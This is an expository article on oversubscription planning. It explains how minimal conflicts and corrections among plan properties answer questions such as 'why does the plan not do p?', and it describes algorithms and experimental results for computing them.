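# Explaining the space of feasible plans through conflicts among plan properties

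## Why is a single plan not enough for the user?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions leading from one situation to another. A user describes the world, the available actions and the goal, and a program called a planner searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. Its applications range from package delivery to the daily activities of Mars rovers. A planner usually returns one plan, and the user may well wonder what other plans were possible.

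Domshlak and Mirkis (2015), in *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search*, use a delivery problem small enough to check by hand. It has two packages, x and y, and one truck, which can drive only from A to B and from B to C. Three state variables record where the truck is (A, B or C) and where each package is (A, B, C or on the truck). A state gives each variable a value, and in the initial state the truck is at A and both packages are at B. Every action has preconditions, which are values that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the values it changes. For example, loading x at B requires both the truck and x to be at B, and puts x on the truck. Every action also has a cost, here one unit for each drive, load or unload.

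A classical plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal is true, with each action's preconditions met when it is executed. If the goal is to have both packages at C, the shortest plan has six actions: drive to B, load x, load y, drive to C, unload x, unload y. The classical model makes simplifying assumptions: a finite, static world with one actor, no simultaneous actions, no explicit time and no uncertainty (Nau 2025, *Deterministic Representation and Acting*).

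### More goals than the budget allows

Suppose the truck has a budget of four units. Delivering one package takes exactly four actions, so either package can reach C but not both. A classical planner that must deliver both can only report failure. In *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (2004), David Smith described this situation as common at NASA, where he worked. Telescopes such as Hubble receive many more observation requests than they can accommodate, and a rover can reach only a few of the rocks that geologists would like to visit. Most planners of the time still required a fixed goal and returned no plan unless they could achieve all of it.

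Oversubscription planning deals with this by splitting the goal into hard goals, which every plan must meet, and soft goals, which the user would like met but may give up. An oversubscription task is a tuple τ = (V, A, c, I, G_hard, G_soft, b), made up of the variables, actions, action costs, initial state, hard goals, soft goals and cost bound. An action sequence is a plan for τ if it is executable from I, its costs sum to at most b, and all hard goals are true at the end, whether or not any soft goals are.

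The plan space is the set of all plans that a task allows, and small changes to the task can change it a great deal. In the truck example, if delivering x is a hard goal and the budget stays at four, the only plan is to drive, load x, drive, and unload x. If both deliveries are soft goals, the plan space also includes plans that deliver y instead and plans that deliver nothing, including the empty sequence, which uses none of the budget and breaks no hard goal.

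State variables can also encode a resource limit. The lecture slides *Explainable AI Planning* (Hoffmann and Magazzeni, 2019) describe a task with two trucks and three packages, P0, P1 and P2, each with its own destination. Each truck's fuel level is a state variable. Driving requires an amount of fuel that depends on the road as a precondition, and lowers the level by that amount as an effect. One truck starts with 13 units of fuel and the other with none. All three deliveries are soft goals, and 13 units are enough to deliver any two packages but not all three.

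The standard way to choose which two the truck should deliver is to give every soft goal a number for its value and let the planner find the plan with the highest total. Domshlak and Mirkis set the problem up this way, with the planner looking for the most valuable end state it can reach within the budget. If users can supply the right numbers, a single plan is enough, because the planner can return the best one. The case for telling users about the rest of the plan space therefore depends on how often they cannot supply those numbers.

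### Why users struggle to put values on their goals

A single plan is not enough partly because the resources a goal needs depend on which other goals the plan pursues. In an example from Smith's 2004 paper, a rover has eight units of energy. On its own, a rock sample at the first site would use seven units, a photograph there five, and a photograph at a second site also five. The rover can take the sample and the first photograph, or both photographs, because most of the energy goes into driving and the tasks share the drive. Adding up the separate figures would wrongly rule out both combinations. A geologist deciding whether the second photograph is worth having needs to know what it would displace, and the separate figures don't show that.

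People also have trouble with the values themselves. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed two decades of decision research and reported that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. Logically equivalent questions produce systematically different answers, which should not happen if people were only reporting values they already had.

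Formal methods for extracting such values demand a lot of the user. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) gives a typical question from one of them: all else being equal, is it better to have 30 square metres an hour from the city centre or 20 square metres five minutes away? Many such questions yield a precise model, but only if the user already knows the trade-offs well. The order of the questions can also produce misleading answers. In the paper's housing example, a student wants somewhere unfurnished and has no preference about the type of accommodation. If the system asks about type first, she may answer "apartment" because apartments are more often unfurnished, and the system then steers her away from the unfurnished studio that would have suited her best. Other researchers have reduced the burden by asking only the most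 informative questions, so the objection is mainly to assuming that users already know their answers.

The alternative is to show people options and let them react. Viappiani and colleagues tested a version of this with 40 users, adding suggestions chosen to bring out preferences the users had not yet stated. The suggestions raised the accuracy of users' final choices by up to 78% for about the same effort. However, the users were searching a catalogue of items, which is simpler than choosing a plan with many interacting parts.

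Evidence from planning itself is more recent and rests largely on simulation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, studied travel requests that were stricter than what the user would accept. For example, a user might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but happily accept a lower rating if the meals were much cheaper. An AI agent had ten units of feedback with which to revise the request. Its score combined the share of acceptable plans that the revised request allowed with the share of allowed plans that were acceptable. With one model, the agent scored 5.3 out of 100 when it asked about preferences and 15.0 when it showed plans that the request had ruled out. But the simulated user was designed to answer without numbers or thresholds, so the experiment partly assumes that users can't state their preferences precisely, which is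 why asking fails. A smaller check with 20 people seems more telling. In every scenario with a real trade-off, most participants chose the plan that the original request excluded, though they were judging for a described traveller rather than themselves.

### Planning as proposal, criticism and revision

Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, concluded from the same difficulty that people should use planners while they are still working out what they want. His main example was the Mars Exploration Rover mission. During its first year, a science working group met every Martian night to decide on a rover's activities for the next day. Planetary geologists, atmospheric scientists and biologists met with engineers who knew the instruments, the power system and the driving. Together they wanted more than the time, energy and data storage allowed, and their goals conflicted. For instance,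 a photograph needs good light, while an infrared spectrometer has to be cold and dark.

Planning software came in only after this meeting. A human planner placed the chosen activities on timelines, and a program called MAPGEN filled in the details and flagged any violated constraints. Smith thought this arrangement was quite successful but that the software came in too late. He observed that the scientists started with no clear idea of what was achievable, what their goals should be or how much each was worth. They found out by proposing and examining options.

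Smith therefore described planning as a loop. The planner proposes a plan, and the scientists criticise it, usually by picking out parts they want to keep or change. They turn the criticism into constraints, such as keeping three particular activities but doing the first before 4 pm, and the planner revises the plan to meet them. Smith argued that the planner must therefore accept such constraints easily, offer several plans that differ in substance, and explain its plans. He compared the process to the example-critiquing that Viappiani and colleagues had developed for product search, except that scientists seldom pick one whole plan over another.

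Smith's paper was an invited statement of research challenges. It contains no experiment, and its examples come from a single agency, although he added that crew planning for the International Space Station follows a similar pattern. Later researchers have mostly adopted his account of planning as a starting point. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) still describe planning as a process that begins before the goals are fully defined. They apply this description to an everyday case in which parents want to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but the dinner and the match are both in the evening.

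### The question "why does the plan not do p?"

Smith expected users to ask why activity A is in the plan, which is fairly easy to answer by tracing which later actions or goals in the plan depend on A. He thought it much harder to explain why the planner left out goal G or ignored preference P. Such questions come up constantly in an oversubscribed task, because every plan omits something that somebody wanted.

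Suppose that, in the task with 13 units of fuel, the planner proposes to deliver P1 and P2, and the user asks why it does not deliver P0. The plan shows only that P0 stays where it is. Delivering P0 might be impossible, it might require giving up something else, or it might be possible without giving up anything. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) presents a planning tool built around Smith's loop. The planner in this tool enforces only the goals that the user has selected, and any other soft goal that comes true does so by chance. A goal can therefore be missing simply because the user did not select it.

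Smith suggested planning again with the missing goal enforced and comparing the two plans. If the new plan delivers P0 and P1, the user would naturally but wrongly conclude that delivering P0 means giving up P2. Another plan delivers P0 and P2 but not P1. The new plan may also take a different road for reasons unrelated to P0. The user needs to know that no plan delivers P0, P1 and P2 together. Because this is a claim about the whole plan space, a single plan could refute it, but even a handful of plans cannot establish it.

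Rebecca Eifler, Michael Cashmore, Jörg Hoffmann, Daniele Magazzeni and Marcel Steinmetz built an explanation method on this observation in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, published at the 2020 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The user asks about a plan property, which is a yes-or-no statement about a plan, such as "P0 reaches its destination". Instead of presenting one alternative plan with that property, the method identifies what all such plans must do without. The answer to "why does the plan not do p?" is then "because then you would have to give up q or r". In the fuel example, delivering P0 would mean giving up P1 or P2, and the user can decide which of them matters less without assigning a number to either.

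Sometimes the answer leaves the user fewer options. In one of their benchmark tasks, a rover can collect a soil sample, collect a rock sample and take an image. The budget is three quarters of the lowest known cost of doing all three. The rover can collect both samples within this budget, but it cannot take the image along with either one. A user who asks why the rover takes no image therefore learns that taking one would mean giving up both samples. There are two conflicts here because the image conflicts with each sample separately, whereas the three packages form a single conflict, which dropping any one of them resolves.

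These answers hold for the task as modelled. If the fuel in the delivery task is raised from 13 units to 16, delivering P0 no longer rules out delivering both of the others. The models are also simpler than the setting that inspired them. Smith's rover plans involved simultaneous activities, time windows and uncertain energy use, and the 2020 algorithms do not handle the uncertainty. Eifler and colleagues point out that their definition of an exclusion applies unchanged to any set of plans, however the task generates it. Computing exclusions for richer tasks is a separate and harder problem.

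## What does it mean for some plan properties to exclude others?

An exclusion is a kind of entailment. One statement entails another when the first cannot be true without the second. Eifler and colleagues define entailment over the plans of a single task, whereas logicians usually define it over all conceivable situations. If Π is the plan space, a property p entails a property q in Π when every plan in Π that satisfies p also satisfies q.

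Every ordinary entailment also holds in the plan space. "P0 and P1 are delivered" entails "P0 is delivered", whatever the trucks can do. Some entailments hold only in the plan space. In the fuel example, "P0 is delivered" entails "P1 or P2 is not delivered" because no plan delivers all three packages, although logic alone does not rule this out. The plan space determines which situations count as possible, as a knowledge base does in ordinary logic. Adding plans to it can destroy entailments but never create them, since each new plan is a potential counterexample, and removing plans has the opposite effect. If no plan satisfies p, then p entails everything.

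Checking an entailment is a planning problem. The entailment from p to q fails exactly when some plan satisfies p and violates q, so a program can check it by searching for such a plan. In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, Eifler (2025) proves that this problem is PSPACE-complete, like deciding whether a task has a plan at all. Both are therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

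### From exclusions to minimal conflicts

Let A and B be two sets of plan properties with no member in common. A excludes B if every plan that satisfies all of A fails at least one property in B. In logical notation, where ⋀A means that all properties in A hold:

Π ⊨ ⋀A ⇒ ¬⋀B

Many true exclusions contain irrelevant properties. Suppose the delivery task had a fourth package, P3, that a truck could always deliver without using fuel. Delivering P0 and P3 would then exclude delivering both P1 and P2, even though delivering P3 does not contribute to the conflict. An exclusion is non-dominated if removing any properties from A, from B or from both would make it false. A smaller A makes the exclusion apply to more plans, and a smaller B narrows down what those plans must give up, so the non-dominated exclusions are the most informative.

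They correspond exactly to the minimal conflicts, which are the sets of properties that no plan satisfies together, though each smaller subset can be satisfied. The proof starts from the fact that A excludes B exactly when no plan satisfies all the properties in A ∪ B.

Suppose first that A ∪ B is a minimal conflict. Since A and B share no properties, removing a property from either one also removes it from the union. Some plan then satisfies all the remaining properties, so the smaller exclusion is false and the original one is non-dominated.

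Suppose that A excludes B but A ∪ B is not a minimal conflict. Then A ∪ B has a smaller subset C that no plan satisfies. The part of A in C therefore excludes the part of B in C, and this smaller exclusion dominates the original.

The proof requires A and B to be disjoint. The first 2020 paper did not state this condition, and Eifler's thesis added it. Without the condition, one could write that delivering P0 excludes delivering P0, P1 and P2. The union of the two sides is a minimal conflict, but P0 is redundant on the right-hand side.

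A minimal conflict of n properties therefore stands for 2ⁿ exclusions, one for each way of dividing it between A and B. The conflict among the three packages stands for eight exclusions. For example, delivering P0 excludes delivering both P1 and P2, and delivering both P0 and P1 excludes delivering P2. If either A or B is empty, the exclusion means that the other is impossible by itself. Eifler counts only 2ⁿ − 1 exclusions, leaving out the one with an empty A because it does not answer a question about any particular property.

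Exclusion is also symmetric, so if A excludes B, then B excludes A. The answer "because then you would have to give up P1 or P2" runs from P0 to P1 and P2 only because the user asked about P0.

### A truck task with four properties

The three packages form a single conflict. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, a second paper from 2020, give an example with two conflicts that overlap. Two trucks, T0 with 5 units of fuel and T1 with 7, have to deliver three packages. All the deliveries are hard goals, and the four soft goals concern how the trucks carry them out:

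1. T1 uses the road between L0 and L4.
2. T0 does not use the road between L0 and L1.
3. T1 does not use the road between L1 and L2.
4. The same truck delivers P0 and P1.

The minimal conflicts are {2,3} and {1,2,4}. The first means that in every plan, T0 uses the road between L0 and L1 or T1 uses the road between L1 and L2. The second means that any two of properties 1, 2 and 4 can hold together, but not all three.

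These two sets are enough to sort all 16 combinations of the four properties into feasible and infeasible. Any infeasible combination contains a minimal conflict, which one can find by removing properties as long as the remaining ones still conflict. A combination is therefore feasible exactly when it contains no minimal conflict. Four combinations contain {2,3} and two contain {1,2,4}, but this counts the full set twice, so five combinations are infeasible and 11 are feasible.

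| Number of properties | Feasible | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty set | none |
| 1 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | none |
| 2 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,4}, {3,4} | {2,3} |
| 3 | {1,3,4} | {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {2,3,4} |
| 4 | none | {1,2,3,4} |

A planning tool that has stored the minimal conflicts can use this test instead of running a planner. Schmalz, Groß and colleagues built such a version of the iterative planning tool in *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations* (2026). It took a few seconds to check whether a user's selection was feasible, whereas computing a plan took 25 seconds on average and up to five minutes.

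Three of the feasible combinations are maximal solvable sets, meaning that no further property can join them: {1,3,4}, {2,4} and {1,2}. The properties that each one leaves out form a minimal correction, so a user who wanted all four properties can give up {2}, {1,3} or {3,4}. A correction is minimal if the user cannot keep any property in it without giving up something else, but it may not be the best choice. Giving up {2} loses the fewest properties, but a user who badly wants T0 to stay off that road may prefer to lose two others.

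### How conflicts and corrections determine each other

The minimal corrections also follow from the conflicts. The properties the user keeps are feasible only if they contain no minimal conflict, so the user must give up at least one member of every conflict. A set that contains at least one member of each set in a collection is called a hitting set, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a hitting set. The minimal corrections are therefore exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts. In the truck task, property 2 belongs to both conflicts, so giving it up is enough. If the user keeps property 2, they have to give up property 3 to resolve {2,3} and either 1 or 4 to resolve {1,2,4}.

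Conversely, the minimal conflicts are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal corrections. A set of properties is infeasible exactly when no maximal solvable set contains all of it. This means it has at least one member outside each maximal solvable set, and therefore at least one member in each minimal correction. If the minimal corrections are {2}, {1,3} and {3,4}, every minimal hitting set contains property 2 and covers the other two corrections with either property 3 or properties 1 and 4. This recovers the minimal conflicts {2,3} and {1,2,4}.

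The second 2020 paper describes a simpler way to get from maximal solvable sets to conflicts. This method adds each missing property, one at a time, to each maximal solvable set and keeps the results that contain no smaller result. It fails on the paper's own example, where it produces {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {2,3,4} but misses the conflict {2,3}. It could produce {2,3} only by adding a property to {2} or {3}, and neither is a maximal solvable set. Eifler's thesis uses hitting sets instead.

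None of this is specific to planning. According to *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012), researchers have discovered the relation several times, and the earliest known version comes from Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems. Reiter's conflicts were sets of components that could not all be working, given how the system behaved, and his diagnoses were minimal sets of components whose failure would explain that behaviour. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) states the relation in both directions for logical constraints.

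The definitions also apply to planning. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) makes only one assumption about the constraints, which is that adding more of them to an unsatisfiable set never makes it satisfiable. Plan properties meet this condition because a plan that satisfies a set of properties also satisfies every subset of it.

### Global and local explanations

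A global explanation describes the dependencies among all the chosen properties at once. Eifler and colleagues' most general definition includes every entailment between logical formulas over the soft goals, treating formulas as equivalent if the same plans satisfy them. Even four soft goals can produce 2¹⁶ = 65,536 groups of equivalent formulas. They doubted that this version was useful in practice and restricted the global explanation to non-dominated exclusions, which the minimal conflicts represent compactly. The global explanation of the truck task is then just {2,3} and {1,2,4}.

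A local explanation answers a question about one set of properties A. It consists of every set B that A excludes, unless A also excludes a smaller part of B. Only B has to be minimal here, because the user has already fixed A.

To find these sets, one can move A from the soft goals into the hard goals and compute the minimal conflicts of the modified task. The plans of the modified task are exactly the original plans that satisfy A, so none of them satisfies B if and only if no original plan satisfies A ∪ B, that is, if A excludes B. The same holds for every subset of B, so the minimal conflicts of the modified task are the local explanation. If the global explanation is already available, one can instead get the local explanation by deleting the members of A from each conflict and discarding any result that contains a smaller one.

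Suppose a user of the truck task asks why the plan does not satisfy property 1. Deleting 1 from the two conflicts leaves {2,3} and {2,4}. The answer in the second 2020 paper uses only {2,4}: if T1 took the road between L0 and L4, either T0 would have to drive between L0 and L1, or different trucks would have to deliver P0 and P1. The definition in the first paper also includes {2,3} in the local explanation, but properties 2 and 3 are incompatible whether or not the plan satisfies property 1, so mentioning that conflict would not help the user.

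Eifler's thesis fixes this by including only properties that the current plan satisfies. No plan satisfies both 2 and 3, so {2,3} can no longer appear in an answer. The answer now depends on the current plan. If that plan satisfies 2 and 4, adding property 1 means giving up one of them. If it satisfies only 3 and 4, the user can add property 1 without giving up either, because {1,3,4} is feasible.

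Some questions remove a conflict from the local explanation. If the user insists on property 3, the two conflicts become {2} and {1,2,4}. The second contains the first, so the explanation is that property 2 is impossible. This can make local explanations much shorter than global ones. The thesis includes a Mars rover task with six possible measurements and ten minimal conflicts. If the scientists insist on both measurements of a rock (a soil sample and an X-ray image), the ten conflicts reduce to three single measurements that the rover can no longer take. The only other measurement it can still take is an ordinary image of a group of craters.

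### How many conflicts there can be

No minimal conflict can contain another, so n properties can have at most as many minimal conflicts as there are ways to choose n/2 of them, rounding down if n is odd. This limit is 252 for 10 properties and 92,378 for 19. A task with 10 properties reaches it if every set of four properties is feasible but no set of five is. Actual tasks may have far fewer minimal conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues used one with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts.

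The same limit applies to minimal corrections, but a task can have many conflicts and few corrections. Suppose a truck has two packages for each of five customers and time to visit only four of them. Any set of one package per customer is a minimal conflict, so there are 2⁵ = 32 minimal conflicts. There are only five minimal corrections, each leaving out both packages for one customer. The numbers are reversed if someone wants to attend ten events in five time slots, two in each. There are five minimal conflicts, one per slot, and 32 minimal corrections, each skipping one event per slot.

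Conflicts and corrections contain the same information, but one list can be much easier to read than the other. Eifler suggests that corrections could sometimes give users a more compact answer, particularly when they ask how to make a task solvable.

### What the minimal conflicts leave out

The minimal conflicts show which properties can be satisfied together, but not how much of the budget this takes or how many plans achieve it. Every plan within the budget counts equally, so a user cannot tell whether {1,3,4} needs nearly all of the trucks' fuel or leaves plenty to spare. Similarly, a combination counts as feasible whether one plan satisfies it or thousands do.

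The conflicts also don't reflect differences between plans that the chosen properties don't cover. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023), which treats the search for good sets of soft goals as a diagnosis problem, gives the example of a user who may care about the order in which a plan achieves its goals, such as visits to several people. Two plans that achieve the same goals in different orders look identical unless one of the properties concerns the order.

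Less obviously, the conflicts also don't generally show whether one property guarantees another. A combination of properties is feasible if some plan satisfies it, possibly along with other properties. Suppose every plan in the truck task satisfied exactly {1,3,4}, exactly {2,4} or exactly {1,2}. Property 3 would then guarantee properties 1 and 4, because only the first kind of plan satisfies it. Now add a plan that satisfies only property 3. Property 3 no longer guarantees either of them, but the minimal conflicts are still {2,3} and {1,2,4}.

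Users can recover such implications by including negated properties. A property p entails q exactly when no plan satisfies both p and "not q". If each of these is possible by itself, they form a minimal conflict. The truck task already contains two negated properties, so {2,3} also means that if T0 stays off the road between L0 and L1, T1 must use the road between L1 and L2. To check whether property 3 entails property 1, the user must add "T1 does not use the road between L0 and L4". Adding the negation of every property would reveal exactly which combinations of true and false properties occur. It would also double the number of properties and add a trivial conflict between each property and its negation, so it seems more sensible to add negations only where the user suspects an implication.

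### When several conflicts express one simple fact

A list of conflicts can also hide a simple pattern. One benchmark task in the first 2020 paper, taken from the card game Freecell, has four soft goals, one for finishing each suit. Its budget is three quarters of the lowest known cost of finishing all four. The minimal conflicts are the four possible sets of three suits. A user who asks why the plan does not finish clubs and spades would learn that doing so rules out finishing either hearts or diamonds. This is correct, but it might suggest that clubs and spades are special. Eifler and colleagues note that a better explanation would be that only two suits can be finished, whichever they are.

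The number of conflicts does not reveal such a pattern. An elevator task with four passengers, from the same experiments, also has four minimal conflicts: {1,3}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {1,2,4}. Here passenger 3 differs from the rest, because the elevator can take either passenger 3 alone or any two of the others. A program that summarises conflicts would have to recognise that all four suits are interchangeable in the Freecell task, but only passengers 1, 2 and 4 are interchangeable in the elevator task. The suits are interchangeable only with respect to what is feasible, and finishing one may still take more moves than finishing another.

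In 2020 Eifler and colleagues left the automatic detection of these patterns to future work. Bleukx, Verhaeghe and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Symmetries in MUS Computation*, have since used symmetry to find minimal conflicts in constraint problems, which made the computation significantly faster on highly symmetric problems. They aimed to save time, though, and the user can still be left with a long list of conflicts. In a 2025 thesis, Eifler still treats summaries as an open problem. Eifler gives possible examples, such as "all X-ray images are in conflict with the soil sample", and cautions that the most useful summary may depend on the current plan and on what the user has already asked.

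## How does a planner find every minimal conflict?

Checking whether one combination of properties is feasible requires solving a planning problem, and n properties have 2ⁿ combinations. The truck task has only 16, but a task with 20 properties has more than a million. Running a planner on every combination is rarely practical, so the available methods either use one test to determine whether many combinations are feasible or make each test much faster.

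The iterative planning tool finds all the minimal conflicts before the user starts work and then looks up the answer to each question, so the computation does not have to be instant. In both 2020 papers, the programs had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each task.

### Working down or up through the combinations

The first 2020 paper by Eifler and colleagues describes two ways of searching the combinations with an ordinary planner. Systematic weakening starts with the full set of properties. The planner treats them all as hard goals and either finds a plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, the search moves on to every set with one property fewer. If there is a plan, the search skips that set's subsets, because the same plan satisfies them all.

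In the truck task, weakening takes eight tests:

1. The planner finds no plan for {1,2,3,4}, so the search tries the four sets of three.
2. Of these, only {1,3,4} is feasible. This also settles {1,3}, {1,4} and {3,4}.
3. The pairs still in doubt are {1,2}, {2,3} and {2,4}, and only {2,3} is infeasible.
4. Properties 2 and 3 are each feasible alone, since {1,2} and {1,3,4} are feasible, so the search ends.

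Five of the eight sets were infeasible. The sets {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and {1,2,3,4} all contain {2,3}, so they are not minimal. This leaves {2,3} and {1,2,4} as the minimal conflicts.

Systematic strengthening works in the opposite direction. It starts with the empty set, adds properties to feasible sets and stops at infeasible ones. In the truck task it takes 13 tests: the empty set, the four single properties, the six pairs, {1,2,4} and {1,3,4}. It can skip the other three sets because they contain {2,3}.

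In general, weakening has to test every infeasible set and every maximal solvable set, while strengthening has to test every feasible set and every minimal conflict. Weakening therefore needs fewer tests when most combinations are feasible, and strengthening needs fewer when most are infeasible. Eifler compared the two under different budgets in her 2025 thesis. When the budget was a quarter of the best known cost of achieving all the goals, weakening explored more than 95% of the combinations in most tasks, while strengthening explored no more than a third on average. When the budget was three quarters of that cost, weakening explored fewer combinations than strengthening in most domains.

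Which direction is faster also depends on how long each test takes. A planner can stop as soon as it finds a plan, but to prove that no plan exists, it has to rule out every possible action sequence. Strengthening mostly tests feasible sets, and in Eifler's experiments its average time per test was up to ten times shorter than in the other direction.

### Reusing what the planner learns about dead ends

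All these planner calls explore much the same states, so Eifler and colleagues pass information from one call to the next. A dead end is a state from which no plan can reach the goal within the remaining budget. When the planner encounters one, it derives a reason that may also apply to other states. If it does, the planner can recognise those states as dead ends without searching from them.

They used two existing techniques for this. Conjunction learning looks for groups of facts that cannot be achieved together within the cost bound, even if each fact can be achieved within it alone. Trap learning identifies regions of the state space that contain no goal state and have no way out. Trap learning works when state variables encode the limited resource, as with the trucks' fuel, but the 2020 version cannot handle a separate cost bound.

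The direction of the search determines how much of this information remains valid. Suppose the planner has shown that, from a certain state, T1 can no longer use the road between L0 and L4. That state is a dead end for every set that contains property 1. Strengthening only adds properties, so the result still holds in later calls. Weakening may remove property 1, and the state may then lead to a plan. The program therefore records which goals each result depends on and keeps only the results that still apply.

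### What the first experiments found

Eifler and colleagues tested both searches on 1,517 tasks from 45 domains of the International Planning Competition, whose tasks researchers use to compare planners. They made every goal a soft goal and set the cost bound to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 of the best known cost of achieving all of them. They left out tasks with 32 or more goals.

For comparison, they ran two planners that look for a single plan. The optimal planner finds the lowest-cost plan that achieves all the goals, with no cost bound. The oversubscription planner finds the most valuable plan within the bound. Finding all the conflicts seems harder than either task, so they wanted to see how far coverage would fall.

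With the tightest budget, the best version of the search found all minimal conflicts in 1,026 tasks, while the optimal planner solved 828 and the oversubscription planner solved 1,088. Larger budgets meant more states to explore, and the search solved fewer tasks. At 0.5 it solved 714, while the two planners solved 828 each. At 0.75 it solved 580, while the optimal planner solved 828 and the oversubscription planner solved 705.

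Eifler and colleagues concluded that the analysis is "reasonably feasible", noting that it matched or beat optimal planning in 37 of the 45 domains at the tightest bound, 25 at the middle one and 16 at the loosest. These counts use the best of four versions in each domain, which is somewhat generous because a user would not know in advance which one to run.

Conjunction learning helped mostly when the budget was tight. At a budget of 0.25, it raised weakening's coverage from 846 to 1,005 and strengthening's from 963 to 1,026. At 0.5, it raised weakening's coverage from 637 to 694 but lowered strengthening's from 714 to 690. At 0.75, it lowered weakening's coverage from 547 to 528 and strengthening's from 580 to 522, presumably because learning took more time than it saved.

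#### How many conflicts the tasks had

In most domains, the average number of minimal conflicts was below 20. The largest number was 3,060, in Gripper, a domain where a robot carries balls from one room to another. These figures cover only the tasks the programs could solve, and harder tasks may have more conflicts.

Eifler's thesis gives more complete results, using faster programs and a slightly different set of tasks. About half of the tasks had six or fewer minimal conflicts at each of the three bounds, but more than a hundred tasks at each bound had over 100. The maximum was now 74,613, again in Gripper. That is exactly the number of ways to choose six balls out of 22, as one would expect if the robot had time to move any five of the 22 balls but never six. If so, the whole list could be replaced by a sentence saying that the robot can move any five balls but no more.

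A larger budget can produce more conflicts. When the budget is too small for any single property, each property is a conflict by itself. As the budget grows, some properties become feasible alone but not together, and the number of conflicts often rises. It then falls, reaching zero once the budget is enough to satisfy all the properties together. Eifler found this pattern to be common in tasks such as parcel delivery, where each goal can be achieved independently of the others.

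#### Why longer questions are cheaper to answer

A program can also wait for the user's question and compute only the local explanation. The properties in the question then become hard goals, so fewer are left to combine. With ten properties, a question about one of them leaves 2⁹ = 512 combinations to test, a question about five leaves 32, and a question about all ten leaves one.

Eifler and colleagues measured the effect of question size at the 0.75 bound, using weakening with conjunction learning on tasks with at least six goals. For each task they drew ten random questions of each size from one to five properties. Larger questions took less time, produced fewer conflicts, and were more often answered within the limits. Coverage was higher than that of optimal planning in only two of the 37 domains with one-property questions, but in six with five-property questions. Compared with the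 oversubscription planner, the number of domains rose from five to 13. Five-property questions produced fewer than seven conflicts on average in all but three domains.

Real questions may save less work than these figures suggest, because a user who asks why the plan does not do p names only one property, which saves the least. This makes it more attractive to compute the global explanation in advance, since the program then does the work once for all possible questions.

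### One symbolic search for all combinations

Weakening and strengthening repeat a lot of work, even when they share dead ends, because every planner call starts from the same initial state with the same actions and budget, and only the goals differ. The second 2020 paper by Eifler and colleagues avoids this repetition by exploring the reachable states only once.

One of its two methods stores these states in a binary decision diagram, a graph that represents a set of states. To check whether a state belongs to the set, one starts at the top and follows one of two arrows at each node, depending on one bit of the state, until one reaches "yes" or "no". The diagram stores identical parts only once, so a fairly small graph can often represent an enormous number of states.

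The search starts with a diagram that represents only the initial state. It then builds diagrams for the states reachable at each higher cost, processing whole sets of states at a time, until the diagrams cover every state reachable within the budget. If any of these states satisfies all the hard and soft goals, there are no conflicts and the program can stop.

Otherwise the program runs weakening or strengthening as before, but without calling a planner. To test a combination, it builds a second, small diagram of all the states, reachable or not, in which the hard goals and the chosen properties are true. It then intersects the two diagrams. The combination is feasible exactly when the intersection is not empty.

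In the truck task, the combination {1,2} is feasible if the intersection contains a state in which all three packages have arrived, T1 has used the road between L0 and L4, and T0 has not used the road between L0 and L1. The positions of trucks and packages do not show which roads the trucks took, so the task needs extra state variables to record this.

Eifler later measured the benefit on 1,443 tasks. At the 0.75 bound, replacing the planner calls with symbolic tests raised the number of tasks solved from 483 to 717 for weakening and from 534 to 710 for strengthening. The 2020 paper had reported that the choice between weakening and strengthening hardly mattered once the tests took so little computation. In the thesis, it still mattered at the 0.25 bound, where strengthening solved 127 more tasks than weakening.

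### One explicit search with pruning

The other method in the second 2020 paper examines states one by one, as most planners do. Whenever it reaches a state where all the hard goals are true, it records which soft goals are also true. It discards any set of soft goals contained in another set it has found. Once it has searched all the reachable states, the remaining sets are the maximal solvable sets, and the program converts them into minimal conflicts.

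Much of this search would be wasted, because many states lead only to combinations the program has already found. The program therefore prunes a state, meaning it searches no further from there, if it can show that no new combination is reachable. Showing this requires an estimate of what the remaining budget allows.

The estimate is called hmax. A fact that is already true costs nothing. For any other fact, hmax considers each action that could make it true, and adds the action's cost to the estimate for its most expensive precondition. The estimate for the fact is the lowest of these sums:

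h(f) = min over actions a that achieve f of [ c(a) + max over preconditions p of a of h(p) ]

In the small delivery task, one truck is at A and two packages, x and y, are at B. Getting the truck to B costs one unit, and getting it to C costs two. Loading x costs one unit and requires the truck to be at B, so the estimate for having x on the truck is two. Unloading x at C requires the truck to be at C and x to be on the truck. Both conditions have an estimate of two, and unloading costs one unit, so the estimate for delivering x is 1 + 2 = 3.

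The true cost is four. The hmax estimate is too low because it takes the maximum of the two preconditions' costs instead of finding the cost of achieving both. But it is never too high, so if hmax exceeds the remaining budget, the fact can't be achieved within that budget.

Computing hmax once gives an estimate for every goal. If the estimate for any hard goal exceeds the remaining budget, the program prunes the state. Otherwise, it collects the soft goals whose individual estimates fit within the budget and prunes the state if a set already found contains all of them. This is safe because any combination of soft goals reachable from the state must be a subset of those collected.

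Suppose the search in the truck task has already found a plan that satisfies properties 1, 3 and 4, and then reaches a state where T0 has used the road between L0 and L1. Property 2 can no longer become true, so its estimate is infinite. At most, the other three properties are still achievable. The search already has a plan for those, so it can prune the state, however much fuel is left.

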